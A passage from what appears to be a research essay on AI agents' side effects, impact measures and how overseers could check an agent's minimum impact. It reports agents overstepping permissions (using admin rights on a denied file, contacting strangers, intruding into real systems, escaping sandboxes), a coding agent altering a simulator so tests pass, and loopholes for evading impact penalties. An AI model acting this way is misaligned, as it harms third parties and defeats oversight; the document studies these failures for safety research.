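The excess fell by almost two thirds in the Claude models but ended close to where it began in the GPT models. Greater skill can evidently come with smaller edits, but it does not guarantee them.

Size alone did not produce them either. In Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of models that differ mainly in size, the average excess rose from 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter model to 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter one. This is weaker evidence about skill than it appears, because the larger model repaired slightly fewer bugs in a related comparison with slightly different prompts (78.2% against 80.3%). The averages also leave out failed repairs, so the two figures do not cover exactly the same bugs.

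A large excess usually indicates unnecessary edits. One reviewer examined 100 successful repairs with a high excess and judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were reasonable alternatives and 4 were unclear. But the functions averaged only about ten lines, and a long repair is not always harmful. In real software, an extra check on the input might prevent a later failure.

### When the usual route is blocked

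In all these tests except the ambiguous requests, an agent could finish the task by ordinary means. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do when they can't. The researchers gave agents simple jobs, such as summarizing a file, and nobody tried to trick the agents. Each test simulated an everyday fault, such as a missing file, a web page error or a denied permission.

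Of 2,000 runs with a fault, 1,297 (65%) included behaviour that the researchers rated as medium or high risk. The agents did not tell the user about roughly half of these behaviours. The 406 successful runs without a fault, scored the same way, included only one medium-risk behaviour and no high-risk ones, so a test without faults would have revealed almost none of the risky behaviour.

In one run, a website repeatedly refused an agent's requests for a dataset because the agent was sending too many. The agent kept widening its search, found the site owner's CV and contact details, and sent the owner an unsolicited email asking for the data. In another run, an agent without permission to read a file discovered that it had administrator rights and used them to print a large set of system settings. These included the secret it was looking for and the researchers' access key to OpenAI's services.

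When a file the task needs does not exist, no policy can complete the task, so the task has no necessary impact. The right response is to report the problem and stop. The agents kept trying instead, and runs with a fault took two to three times as many steps as runs without one. Among the runs with a fault, those with unsafe behaviour were longer on average.

Jha and colleagues sorted the risky behaviours into 13 types. Five became steadily more common as models became more capable, both from GPT-4o through GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and from the smallest version of GPT-5.4 to the largest. These five included searching through unrelated files and getting round restrictions on websites, which a weak agent might not manage even if it tried. The other eight types showed no steady rise. Most of the runs used GPT-5, so the evidence about other models is thin. Giving GPT-5 more time to think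 did not reduce the risky behaviour.

The percentages also depend on what counts as unsafe. A language model labelled the behaviours, and its labels matched those of human experts 96.5% of the time. A second model labelled a sample of the runs, and its labels matched the first model's on whether a run contained unsafe behaviour in 82% of cases.

### Real intrusions and suspected tests

Several incidents in 2026 were similar but involved far more capable agents and real victims. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, assessed four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

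Anthropic concluded that the models pursued no goal except the exercise. It blamed recklessness and a tendency to interpret the evidence in whatever way let the model continue. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated despite strong signs that they were real. In later reruns, it stopped only when the researchers gave it unambiguous evidence. An internal model of roughly equal ability stopped its attack as soon as it concluded that the systems were real, although it continued in most of its reruns. Skill therefore does not explain why the two models behaved differently.

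Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes cases beyond these four, from a separate exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organizations.

Such exercises are a poor guide to ordinary use because the model is told to break into something and its usual safeguards are off. In its own everyday use of a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety controls or weakening permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. In those cases, the model was again trying to finish the user's task. This percentage is not directly comparable with the 9 runs in 43, because a single run can contain many responses.

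Newer Claude models have done better in tests based on these problems. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Anthropic has also reported progress with sandboxes, closed-off computing environments that a model is supposed to stay inside. In controlled tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped from them less often, even though it was better at finding security flaws in software (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). The rise that Jha and colleagues saw in the GPT models is therefore not inevitable.

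It is uncertain how far these improvements extend beyond the tests, because a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity linked at least one choice to an awareness of being tested. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. According to the post, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

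A model that suspects it is being tested on whether it stays in a sandbox may be more careful than usual, so the test may understate how often it would escape. A model that concludes its victims are imaginary may be less careful, in which case the 30% in the simulated incident is too high. In that simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. But Mythos 5 had said the same during the real incident, so it is little reassurance that a model does harm only when it believes nothing is at stake.

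### Rewarding success and rewarding restraint

Training a model to complete tasks also tends to remove mistakes that make the task fail, such as changing the wrong meeting. But if training rewards only the result, it doesn't discourage unnecessary edits or unrequested comments, because the task still succeeds.

Zhu and colleagues tested this with a small model, Qwen3-4B. When they rewarded it only for repairs that passed the tests, it repaired 73.5% of a new set of bugs, with an average excess of 0.189. They then trained the model with a reward of 0.1 minus the excess for a successful repair and −0.2 for a failed one, so a successful repair with an excess above 0.3 scored worse than a failure. With this reward, the model repaired 78.2% of the bugs, with an average excess of 0.050. Its score on a general coding test was 33.2%, compared with 32.6% before the training, so the smaller edits did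 not come from a broad gain in skill.

The restraint also carried over to real bugs in Java, although all the training was in Python. The average excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060. The model repaired only about 7% of those bugs with or without the training, so this result covers few repairs.

Restraint did not reduce task success in that experiment, but it can. *Task Success Is Not Enough* also tested a policy of asking the user for confirmation. It reduced the rate of unauthorized changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but their success rates fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. An agent can still fix a bug with a smaller edit, but it has not yet finished the task when it stops to ask a question. A developer who judges agents only by the tasks they complete would see the lower success rates but not the reduction in unauthorized changes.

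Some cases lie between a mistake and doing too much. An agent that forwards one of two matching emails has exceeded its instructions, but it may not have noticed the second email. Better judgement should help with this, and there is some evidence that it does. On the ambiguous requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro acted without asking in 20.0% of runs, compared with 40.0% for the lighter Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4 also acted without asking less often than GPT-5.4-mini, as did Claude Opus 4.6 compared with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but these differences were smaller.

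More skill is less likely to reduce damage when the agent has already noticed the limit. An agent that receives a "permission denied" message and then uses administrator rights to access the contents knows it was denied access. A less skilled agent might have had to stop at the message.

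## Why a harder search for the minimum can find harmful plans

Few of the agents in these tests were trying to keep their impact as low as possible. A designer might correct this by having the agent compare every plan that would complete the task and carry out the one with the lowest impact. But an agent can compare only measured impacts. Let I(π) now stand for the true impact of a plan π, meaning the figure people would settle on if they knew everything the plan would change, and let e(π) be the error in measuring it. The agent then minimizes

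$$\hat I(\pi) = I(\pi) + e(\pi).$$

The proof that new skills cannot raise the minimum also applies to measured impacts, because adding measurements to a list cannot raise the lowest one. But new skills can raise the true impact of the plan with the lowest measurement.

### Lucky readings

Suppose every plan has a true impact of 10, and the agent's measurement of each plan has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of the measurements then lie between 9 and 11.

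| Plans compared | Average lowest reading | Distance below the truth | True impact of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 6.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 10 |

The distance grows slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which studies how to choose among AI outputs, uses the classical result that the most extreme of N such errors averages at most √(2 ln N), and that this average approaches the bound as N grows.

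Every plan here is equally good, so the search does no damage, but it misleads the overseer. An agent that compares a million plans seems to have halved its impact. An agent that compares only ten seems to have an excess of 8.5 − 5.1 = 3.4, although its plan is no worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this effect the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

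If the plans differ in true impact and the errors all have the same typical size, searching harder does lower the true impact, but by less than it lowers the reading. Suppose the true impacts also vary normally around 10, with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest reading among 1,000 plans is then about 5.4, and the true impact of that plan is about 7.7 on average. With a million plans, the figures are 3.1 and 6.6, so the true impact falls by about half as much as the reading.

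### When the worst plans have the largest errors

An agent can probably measure the impact of familiar plans more accurately than that of unfamiliar ones. Suppose familiar plans have a true impact of 10 and a measurement error with a standard deviation of 1, while unfamiliar plans have a true impact of 22 and a measurement error with a standard deviation of 4.

| Plans of each kind | Lowest familiar reading | Lowest unfamiliar reading | Chance that the agent picks an unfamiliar plan |
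|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 15.8 | under 1% |
| 1,000 | 6.8 | 9.0 | about 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.1 | 2.5 | over 99% |

An agent that picked one of these plans at random would have an average impact of 16. The agent that compares two million plans almost always ends up with an impact of 22.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Whether or Where?*. They study systems that generate many candidates and keep the one with the highest score, which is the same problem with the sign reversed. If the score's errors are normally distributed but largest for the worst candidates, a hard enough search does worse than a random choice. In their simulations, performance eventually fell in four of the six settings of this kind, and in one of those four the score still ranked candidates correctly about 83% of the time. A measure can therefore pass an ordinary accuracy test and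 still be unsafe to minimize.

The effect of a harder search also depends on how the errors are distributed. Normal errors are rarely very large, but heavy-tailed errors are enormous often enough that an extremely low reading is more likely to come from a huge error than from a plan with little impact. Gui and colleagues show that if the errors are independent of the candidates' true value, and that value is bounded, a harder search keeps helping with normal errors but eventually does no better than a random choice with heavy-tailed ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the problem, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and finds the strong form in cases where independent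 errors would have produced only the weak one.

A system can also improve at first as it searches harder, then get worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five possible outputs. One of them appears once in 200 draws and has the highest score, but its true value is 0.10. As the number of draws increases, the average true value of the selected output rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10. The bad output appears about 5% of the time with 10 draws and almost always with 1,000.

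### Search in robots and language models

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on simulated robots. At each decision, a control model proposed several movements, and a physics simulator predicted what each would do. The researchers added errors to the predictions, such as noise of about 10 cm in the positions of objects, and then applied a rule that rejected every movement the simulator predicted to be unsafe. Over the same set of decisions, the rule still selected an unsafe movement 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75, because the larger group of candidates contained more unsafe movements that the simulator predicted to be safe.

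More candidates still helped slightly overall. Under a score that combined safety with progress on the task, the share of runs with a safety violation fell from 10.3% with one candidate to 9.1% with 75, averaged over 60 tasks and three kinds of error. With an accurate simulator it fell to 4.5%, so the errors removed about four fifths of the possible reduction. In some tasks, searching more candidates increased violations. When the robot had to place a banana, they rose from 40% of runs with 5 candidates to 80% with 50, although each figure comes from only ten runs and this task was chosen to illustrate the problem.

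Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare in language models. They examined 65 pairings of a task with a model that scores answers. In six pairings, all of which involved writing code, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average.

Those tests used only 32 answers per question, and Gui and colleagues prove that no test can rule out a decline when there are more candidates than the test included. If a measure is badly wrong about one plan in a million, an agent that compares 1,000 random plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan, while one that compares 10 million will almost certainly find one. So a measure could work perfectly in years of tests with weaker agents and still fail with the first strong agent.

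### Plans out of a weaker agent's reach

If the definition of impact is flawed, the measurement is wrong in the same way every time rather than at random, and a capable agent can look for plans that exploit the flaw.

Arbital describes an AI that cures cancer and then keeps the world's annual deaths at their previous level. Suppose the cure would prevent 10 million deaths a year, and impact is measured as the change in annual deaths. The cure alone would have an impact of 10 million, while curing cancer and killing 10 million people a year would have an impact of 0. This plan exploits two flaws in the measure, which counts the benefit of the task as impact and allows one change to cancel another. In the drain example, counting the cleared drain as impact made little difference to the robots' excess because every successful method included it. That reasoning fails once an agent can complete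 a task and then undo its benefit.

The measured minimum in this example is 0. If the allowance equals that minimum, an AI that cures cancer and kills nobody exceeds it by 10 million.

Plans that freeze the surroundings exploit a different flaw, which is that the impact measure compares the outcome with the starting state. If people in a building would normally move 100 objects during the day and the robot must move 3, the measured impact is 103 if the robot leaves the people alone and 3 if it locks them all in their rooms. Arbital gives the extreme example of an AI that freezes all the matter in the universe.

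A do-nothing baseline removes the reward for freezing things, but it rewards steering them back to the course they would have taken. In another of Arbital's cases, an AI edits its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had never acted. In a more modest case, an AI might paint a car pink and edit the owner's mind so that the owner doesn't notice. Suppose the impact measure counts the paint as 1, the owner's complaints and repairs as 20, and the editing as 5. The honest plan then scores 21, and the plan that includes the editing scores 6. The measure is flawed because it counts people's reactions in full but undercounts interference with their minds.

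The do-nothing baseline has another flaw when there are several agents. Suppose two robots know only how to use a hammer, and each would break the floor if the other did nothing. Each can then calculate that the floor would break anyway and give itself a reading of 0, yet the owner is left with damage of 40. Arbital credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with identifying this problem.

Robot A can't hold death rates constant or edit anyone's mind, so a measure with all these flaws would be harmless if Robot A used it. For a stronger agent, fixing the flaws one at a time may not be enough. Arbital warns that after each fix, the new best plan may be similar to the old one but not ruled out by the fix.

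### Weaknesses of AUP

AUP avoids some of these traps because it compares the agent's abilities rather than lists of facts about the world. It also adds up the penalties for separate actions, so a later action cannot cancel an earlier penalty. An AI that killed people after curing cancer would increase its total penalty.

Turner's 2018 essay *Towards a New Impact Measure* lists several ways an agent might keep the penalty artificially low. It might arrange its own observations so that its abilities appear unchanged. It might use early actions to reduce the penalty for later ones, or delay an effect until after the fixed period that the penalty covers. It might also hide what it is doing, or dampen people's reactions to it. Turner expected there were more. Even if the agent isn't looking for loopholes, the penalty covers less of an action's long-term effect as the end of the period approaches.

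Naiff and Goel describe another weakness that Armstrong found. An agent could avoid the penalty by building a powerful helper while its own abilities stayed the same. The agent must give up control of the helper, because otherwise the helper's abilities would count as its own. This makes the loophole more worrying, since nobody may be able to stop the helper. Building a helper avoids limits on gaining ability, but it doesn't directly defeat limits on losing it. A measure based on the state of the world would be less vulnerable, because it would count the same damage whichever machine caused it.

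### Allowing only actions that advance the goal

Turner proposed *intent verification* to counter the tricks on the 2018 list. The agent checks whether it expects each action to leave it better able to achieve its goal than doing nothing would. An action that fails this check receives a penalty larger than the value of any task. Tricks that lower the impact penalty usually need at least one step that doesn't help achieve the goal, whereas every step of a plan without tricks should help.

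This rules out the killings in the cancer example, because they do nothing to cure cancer, but it also rules out some good behaviour. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses two cases from earlier work by Krakovna and colleagues. One robot saves a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, collects its reward, and puts the vase back on the belt to restore the baseline. Another opens the front door to go shopping and shuts it again so that the wind won't knock over a vase. Both robots undo an earlier change, but only shutting the door is useful. Intent verification would forbid both actions, since shutting the door doesn't get the shopping done. It would also stop robot B from putting the tiles back, because the drain is already clear by then. Turner acknowledged that the simple version might be too strict, but preferred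 that to one that was too lax.

The rule can also be too lax. If the owner might interrupt the work, locking the owner out makes the drain more likely to get cleared, so the rule allows it. AUP should then penalize the lockout for increasing the agent's power, but that penalty depends on the measure that intent verification was meant to protect.

If the agent plans in large steps, such as "go to the shop and buy food", a useful step could include a harmful detail that goes unnoticed. For this case, Turner suggested that the agent consider only the plan it would choose without any penalty, or one close to it, and follow that plan until the impact becomes too great. Robot D would then start with the hammer, because that is quickest, and stop partway through the floor without trying the hatch. The agent avoids strange low-impact plans because it no longer searches for low-impact plans. Turner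 presented intent verification as a conjecture and left open whether it would be enough.

### Stopping at "low enough"

Another reply is to search less hard. The *soft optimizer* entry on the AI Alignment Forum describes *mild optimization*, in which an AI asked to paint one car pink does so and stops, without trying to raise its score by a tiny amount. Mild optimization can also apply to impact, so that the AI accepts a plan whose impact is low enough instead of looking for the lowest.

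To test this with the earlier example, suppose half the plans are familiar and half are unfamiliar. The agent considers them in random order and takes the first one with a reading at or below some limit.

| Limit | Chance that the chosen plan is unfamiliar | Average true impact |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.4% | 10.0 |
| 7 | 6% | 10.7 |
| 6 | 50% | 16.0 |
| 5 | 97% | 21.7 |

A limit of 9 works very well, and the agent needs to look at only about 13 plans. A limit of 5 is nearly as bad as a full search. The designer therefore needs to know roughly where the readings stop being trustworthy, and can't learn this from the readings alone.

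Mild optimization also conflicts with an allowance equal to the agent's own minimum. With a million plans of each kind, the lowest reading is about 2.5, so an agent that stops at 9 has a measured excess of up to 6.5. The agent can avoid the penalty only by searching as hard as possible. A designer who wants it to stop early must set a looser allowance.

Experiments give mild optimization some support. Khattar and colleagues also tried choosing among the 75 movements at random, with better odds for higher scores. When the simulator underestimated how strongly the robot responded to commands, this raised the share of runs completed safely from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. With noisy object positions the improvement was smaller, and a nearly random choice lost most of the benefit of having candidates to choose from. No single setting was best for every kind of error.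 Gui and colleagues instead limited the number of candidates, choosing the limit with a sample of answers they knew to be right or wrong. This raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points in the six failing cases and by less than 1 point overall. To set such a limit for impact, a designer would need a sample of plans whose true impact is known.

Researchers disagree about whether limiting optimization is worth the lost performance. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for a limit on how hard general-purpose AI systems optimize, because past some point a better score can mean a worse result. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects such limits to reduce performance too much, since they restrict an agent's planning everywhere, including where the score is sound. It considers rewarding plans that a trusted overseer approves of, whatever their measured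 results. The objection about performance is weaker for limits on minimizing impact than for limits on optimizing the task itself. If a robot clears the drain, its owner loses little when it settles for an impact of 9 even though a genuine 8 was available.

Turner speculated that AUP alone might produce mild optimization, because a very long search uses energy and so has an impact of its own. But an agent might respond by rewriting its decision rule, and Turner did not know how to predict the result.

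### Measuring the effects people mind

The remaining reply is to improve the impact measure. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction produces 1 kg of poison and another produces 5 kg of oxygen, the AI will choose the first. Changing the weight of the penalty does not solve this, because the AI will shut the plant down if the weight is high and still prefer the poison if it is low. A more capable AI would have more reactions to choose from and might find one that produces half a kilogram of a more harmful substance.

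They conclude that an impact measure has to include some notion of which effects are bad. This gives up part of the original appeal, which was that designers wouldn't have to write down everything people care about.

They suggest handling offsetting with a map of causes and effects. The agent must not interfere with anything that follows from achieving the goal, but it may undo anything else it changed. The vase is safe because the robot took it off the belt, so the robot must not put it back. Having the shopping doesn't cause the door to be open, so the robot may shut it, and robot B may re-lay its tiles. This handles the examples better than intent verification does. But someone must supply a correct map, which is much harder for a cancer cure than for a front door, and the method needs a task with a clear end.

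Later work has tried other ways to include people's concerns. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) has an agent imagine the consequences of an action and penalizes only the harmful ones. That would spare the oxygen, but penalizing only losses has its own risk, as the off-switch test showed. Overman and Bayati raise the weight of the penalty whenever their system observes a harm, which can't help with harms nobody notices.

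Naiff and Goel propose training a model on people's ratings of impact once it understands the world. They argue that this is easier than teaching it human values because people who disagree about whether an act is good often agree that it is a big change. Where the ratings differ, the designer can use the highest, since overestimating impact makes the agent somewhat less useful but only slightly less safe. Naiff and Goel concede that the model might learn to exploit mistakes in the ratings, and that nobody yet knew how often this would happen.

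Most of these proposals are still far from practical use. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) notes that existing impact measures work only in relatively simple settings such as grid worlds, partly because the agent must observe the complete state of its surroundings.

### Does a more capable agent know better?

An optimist can reply that a more capable agent also understands people better, including that nobody wants a cancer cure that involves killing 10 million people. It can also predict side effects that a weaker agent would miss, such as the flood in the flat below. Lindner and colleagues likewise advise against limiting an agent's ability to predict, because the agent needs it to avoid side effects.

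The optimist has a good case when the errors are random. In the example with a million plans of each kind, the search picks an unfamiliar plan because the errors for those plans have a standard deviation of 4. If better understanding reduces that to below about 3.5, the search will usually pick a familiar plan instead. With a trillion plans of each kind, the standard deviation would have to be below about 2.7. So when the number of plans grows a millionfold, the errors need to shrink by less than a further quarter. If the errors were heavy-tailed, they would have to shrink by more.

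The case is much weaker when the flaw is in the definition. An agent that minimizes changes in the death total may understand that people would be horrified, but this knowledge doesn't change the total. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid and aims to reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and modifies the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. A less capable agent would struggle to get any change accepted. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. They also prove that a limited amount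 of optimization can do better than none, but their proof gives no way to find a suitable limit.

One condition of the proof is that the goal stays fixed while the agent learns about the world. Another is that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about the others, although a second version of the proof relaxes this by grouping similar outcomes. Current language models do not fit these conditions well, because they learn a great deal about what people mind and can apply it to new cases. But this knowledge only helps if it influences which plan the model chooses. In FixedBench, Sonnet 4.6 often recognised that a bug was already fixed and edited the code anyway.

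Marklund and colleagues suggest that agents keep learning what people want while working, partly by asking them. Arbital, like Lindner and colleagues, proposes using the impact measure to decide when to ask, so that the agent consults a person when the reading is high. This would work for robot A's hammer but would miss the cancer plan, which the AI chose because its reading was 0. The agent would therefore also need to ask about plans unlike any that people have already judged, however low their readings are.

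## Whether overseers can compute or check a strong agent's minimum

Even with a perfect impact measure, someone still has to work out the smallest impact the agent could have had. In the drain example, the owner can find it by comparing the three methods on a list, but nobody has a complete list of methods for an agent that can write its own programs or hire contractors.

An overseer might want to compute the minimum, check a figure that somebody else has claimed, or refute a false claim. Refuting is the easiest of these. Suppose robot C's manufacturer claims that the robot's minimum for the drain is 12. Anyone who thinks of the hatch can refute this by describing a single method, provided the overseer confirms that the method has an impact below 12 and that robot C succeeds with it at least 95% of the time. Even an overseer who would never have thought of the hatch can test the success rate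 on similar drains. If robot C succeeds 59 times in a row, the overseer can be 95% confident that its success rate is at least 95%, because a robot with a lower rate would manage such a run less than 5% of the time.

Confirming a true claim takes much more work. To confirm that the minimum is 3, the overseer has to rule out every method with an impact below 3, including methods nobody has thought of. Even a thousand failed attempts to find such a method don't prove that none exists. To compute the minimum, the overseer must both find the gentlest method and rule out anything gentler.

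### How hard planning problems can get

Computer scientists have studied a simplified version of this problem for decades. In STRIPS, a standard format for planning problems, a situation is a list of facts that are each true or false, such as "the hatch is open". Each action has conditions that must hold before the agent can take it, facts that it changes, and a cost, which can stand for its impact. *A Comparison of Unsolvability Certificates in Planning and Model Checking* (Helmert and Schindler, 2026) defines the central question as whether a given task has a plan that costs at most some limit B. Any such plan proves that the answer is yes, but if none exists, the overseer needs another kind of proof.

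Anyone who could answer this question for every B could find the minimum by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. If the minimum is a whole number between 0 and 1,000, ten questions are enough.

The question is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, with no limit on time. A complete problem is as hard as any in the class, so a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for all the others. Most experts believe that no such method exists.

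*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proves that even deciding whether a STRIPS task has any plan is PSPACE-complete. Bylander's earlier *Complexity Results for Planning* (1991) shows that this holds even if each action has only two conditions and changes only two facts. Every action in these tasks has a guaranteed outcome. Necessary impact also covers methods that might fail, so computing it is at least as hard.

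A strong agent's minimum is hard to compute or check partly because there can be so many possible situations. With 100 true-or-false facts, there are 2<sup>100</sup> situations, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Plans can also be very long. The rules of a puzzle with 30 switches can force the agent through every combination, which takes over a billion steps. In such a task, even a plan that refutes a claimed minimum may be too long for an overseer to read.

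Complexity theory also limits what an honest agent can prove. If every true minimum had a short proof that an overseer could check quickly, PSPACE would be no larger than NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have such proofs. Most experts believe PSPACE is larger. *CASP* (2026) makes a similar point about an easier problem, finding the fewest points that touch every link in a network. An algorithm given a perfect prediction of the best answer could repeat it, but under standard assumptions it could not always prove that the answer was best. Similarly, a very capable agent could report the correct minimum but have no proof that its overseer could check.

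These results concern the worst case. Most of the problems that researchers use to test planning software are easier, and the drain is trivial.

### A certificate for a small map

When a short proof exists, the agent can supply it as a *certificate*, which is extra evidence that accompanies an answer and makes it quick to check.

Suppose a job begins in situation s, ends in situation t, and can pass through situations a and b. Five steps are possible, each with a known impact. The route from s to a to b to t has an impact of 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, and the agent wants to show that no route has a lower impact. It labels the situations s = 0, a = 2, b = 3 and t = 5. The overseer then checks that no step raises the label by more than the step's impact.

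| Step | Impact | Rise in the label |
|---|---|---|
| s to a | 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| s to b | 5 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| a to b | 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| a to t | 6 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| b to t | 2 | 5 − 3 = 2 |

Every step passes the check, meaning that it raises the label by at most the step's impact. The label must rise from 0 to 5 on any route from s to t, so the impacts along the route must add up to at least 5. One route has a total impact of 5, so the minimum is 5.

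The overseer doesn't have to compare routes. This map has only three, with impacts of 5, 7 and 8, but a map with 20 stages and two alternative steps at each would have over a million routes, and the overseer would still need only 40 subtractions.

Now suppose the agent has learned to go straight from a to t with an impact of 1, and the overseer doesn't know this is possible. The true minimum falls to 2 + 1 = 3. The new step would fail the check because it raises the label by 3 with an impact of only 1, but the certificate still passes because the step isn't on the overseer's map. If the agent takes the old route, its excess is 2, but the overseer has what looks like a proof that it is 0.

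The proof correctly shows that no route on the map has an impact below 5, but it covers only the actions and impacts that the overseer can list, and any errors in the impact measure carry over to it. More capable agents will probably know more steps that are missing from the map, so such a proof is least informative about the agents that most need checking. The overseer also cannot safely let the agent draw the map, because an agent that is allowed more impact when it seems less skilled gains by understating its skill.

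Pandey (2026), in *The Refutation Gap*, describes an innocent error of this kind. Pandey built software that designs small circuits for ciphers and gave it the wrong version of one cipher's specification. Internal checks could not reveal the mistake because they only compared the circuits with the specification Pandey had supplied. The mistake was discovered because the circuit had 134 gates, while the published figure was 121.

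### Certificates for planning software

An agent cannot write out a label for each of 10<sup>30</sup> situations. Researchers have therefore looked for more compact certificates.

Planning competitions have had a category for optimal plans, those whose actions have the lowest total weight, since 2004. Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson (2023) report in *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning* that there was no general tool for checking that a plan was optimal. They tried two approaches. One limits the total weight to just below the claimed minimum and proves that the task is then impossible. This works for any task, but it can be very slow. Suppose the task is to turn on 20 lights, each with its own switch. A good planner finds the optimal plan after examining 20 situations, but might have to examine over a million to prove that 19 flicks are too few.

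The other approach turns the planner's reasoning into a proof. Suppose the agent must begin with either an action that costs 6, after which the rest of the job costs at least 2, or an action that costs 4, after which the rest costs at least 5. The total is then at least 8, the smaller of 6 + 2 and 4 + 5. The proof combines many small steps like this one.

Mugdan and colleagues tested this approach on 1,827 standard tasks with two versions of a planner, one that searched blindly and one that used a simple estimate of the remaining cost.

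| | Blind search | Search with an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved without a certificate | 700 | 793 |
| Tasks solved with a certificate | 620 | 652 |
| Certificates that the checker confirmed | 607 | 558 |

The losses came from time and memory limits, and the checker never found a false claim. The planner had 30 minutes per task and the checker had four hours. Producing certificates made the planner about ten times slower on average, but even without them it solved fewer than half of the tasks.

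Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, designed a more general certificate. It describes a set of pairs, each consisting of a situation and the cost of reaching it, and proves three things about the set:

1. The starting situation, with a cost of 0, is in the set.
2. If a pair is in the set, any action the agent can take within the cost limit leads to another pair in the set.
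3. No pair in the set is a finished job with a cost below B.

Together these prove that no plan costs less than B. The labels on the small map can prove the same thing if the set contains every pair whose cost is at least its situation's label. A compact formula can often describe such a set without listing its members.

Dold and colleagues proved that, for the planning methods they studied, producing certificates slows a planner by at most a fixed factor, however large the task. They reported no experiments. Traytel (2026) has since checked the mathematics by computer in *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning*, with AI models writing much of the formal proof. But the checker needs a list of the task's actions and their costs, so it would not detect the agent's secret step from a to t.

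Pandey measured the size and checking time of certificates for small circuits. Anyone can count a circuit's gates and test whether it works, but showing that no smaller circuit exists requires a proof. Pandey's software had reported 121 circuits as the smallest possible. Pandey obtained independently checked proofs for 111 of them, and a simple counting argument settled the other ten. The median proof was 1.1 megabytes and took about a quarter of a second to check, while the largest was 301 megabytes and took more than seven minutes. These circuits had at most nine inputs, and the search itself failed at 11, whereas work on real ciphers involves 32 or 64.

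Four of the proofs at first seemed too hard to check because the software stopped the checker early, but all four passed when the checker had enough time. So if an agent can't certify its claimed minimum, that is only weak evidence that the claim is false.

### Rewarding a rival for a gentler plan

Without a certificate, the overseer can ask another AI system to look for a lower-impact plan and reward it for finding one. If this rival succeeds, the overseer only has to check its plan. If it fails, the strength of the evidence that no such plan exists depends on the rival's skill. Suppose the overseer initially sees a 50% chance that a lower-impact plan exists. If the rival would find such a plan 80% of the time, its failure lowers that chance to about 17%. If it would find one only 10% of the time, the chance is still about 47%. The overseer could estimate the rival's skill by testing it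 on tasks with known solutions. A second copy of the agent would be a skilled rival, but it would share the agent's blind spots and might hide a lower-impact plan to help the agent.

*Debate* extends this idea to plans that are too long or complicated for the overseer to check. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and break it into smaller questions until a weaker judge can settle one. Suppose the rival says it has a plan with less impact that takes a billion steps. The judge could ask it to describe the situation halfway through and say how much of the impact falls in each half. The agent then picks the half it thinks is impossible, and they repeat this with that half. Thirty rounds reduce the dispute to a single step, because 2<sup>30</sup> is just over a billion.

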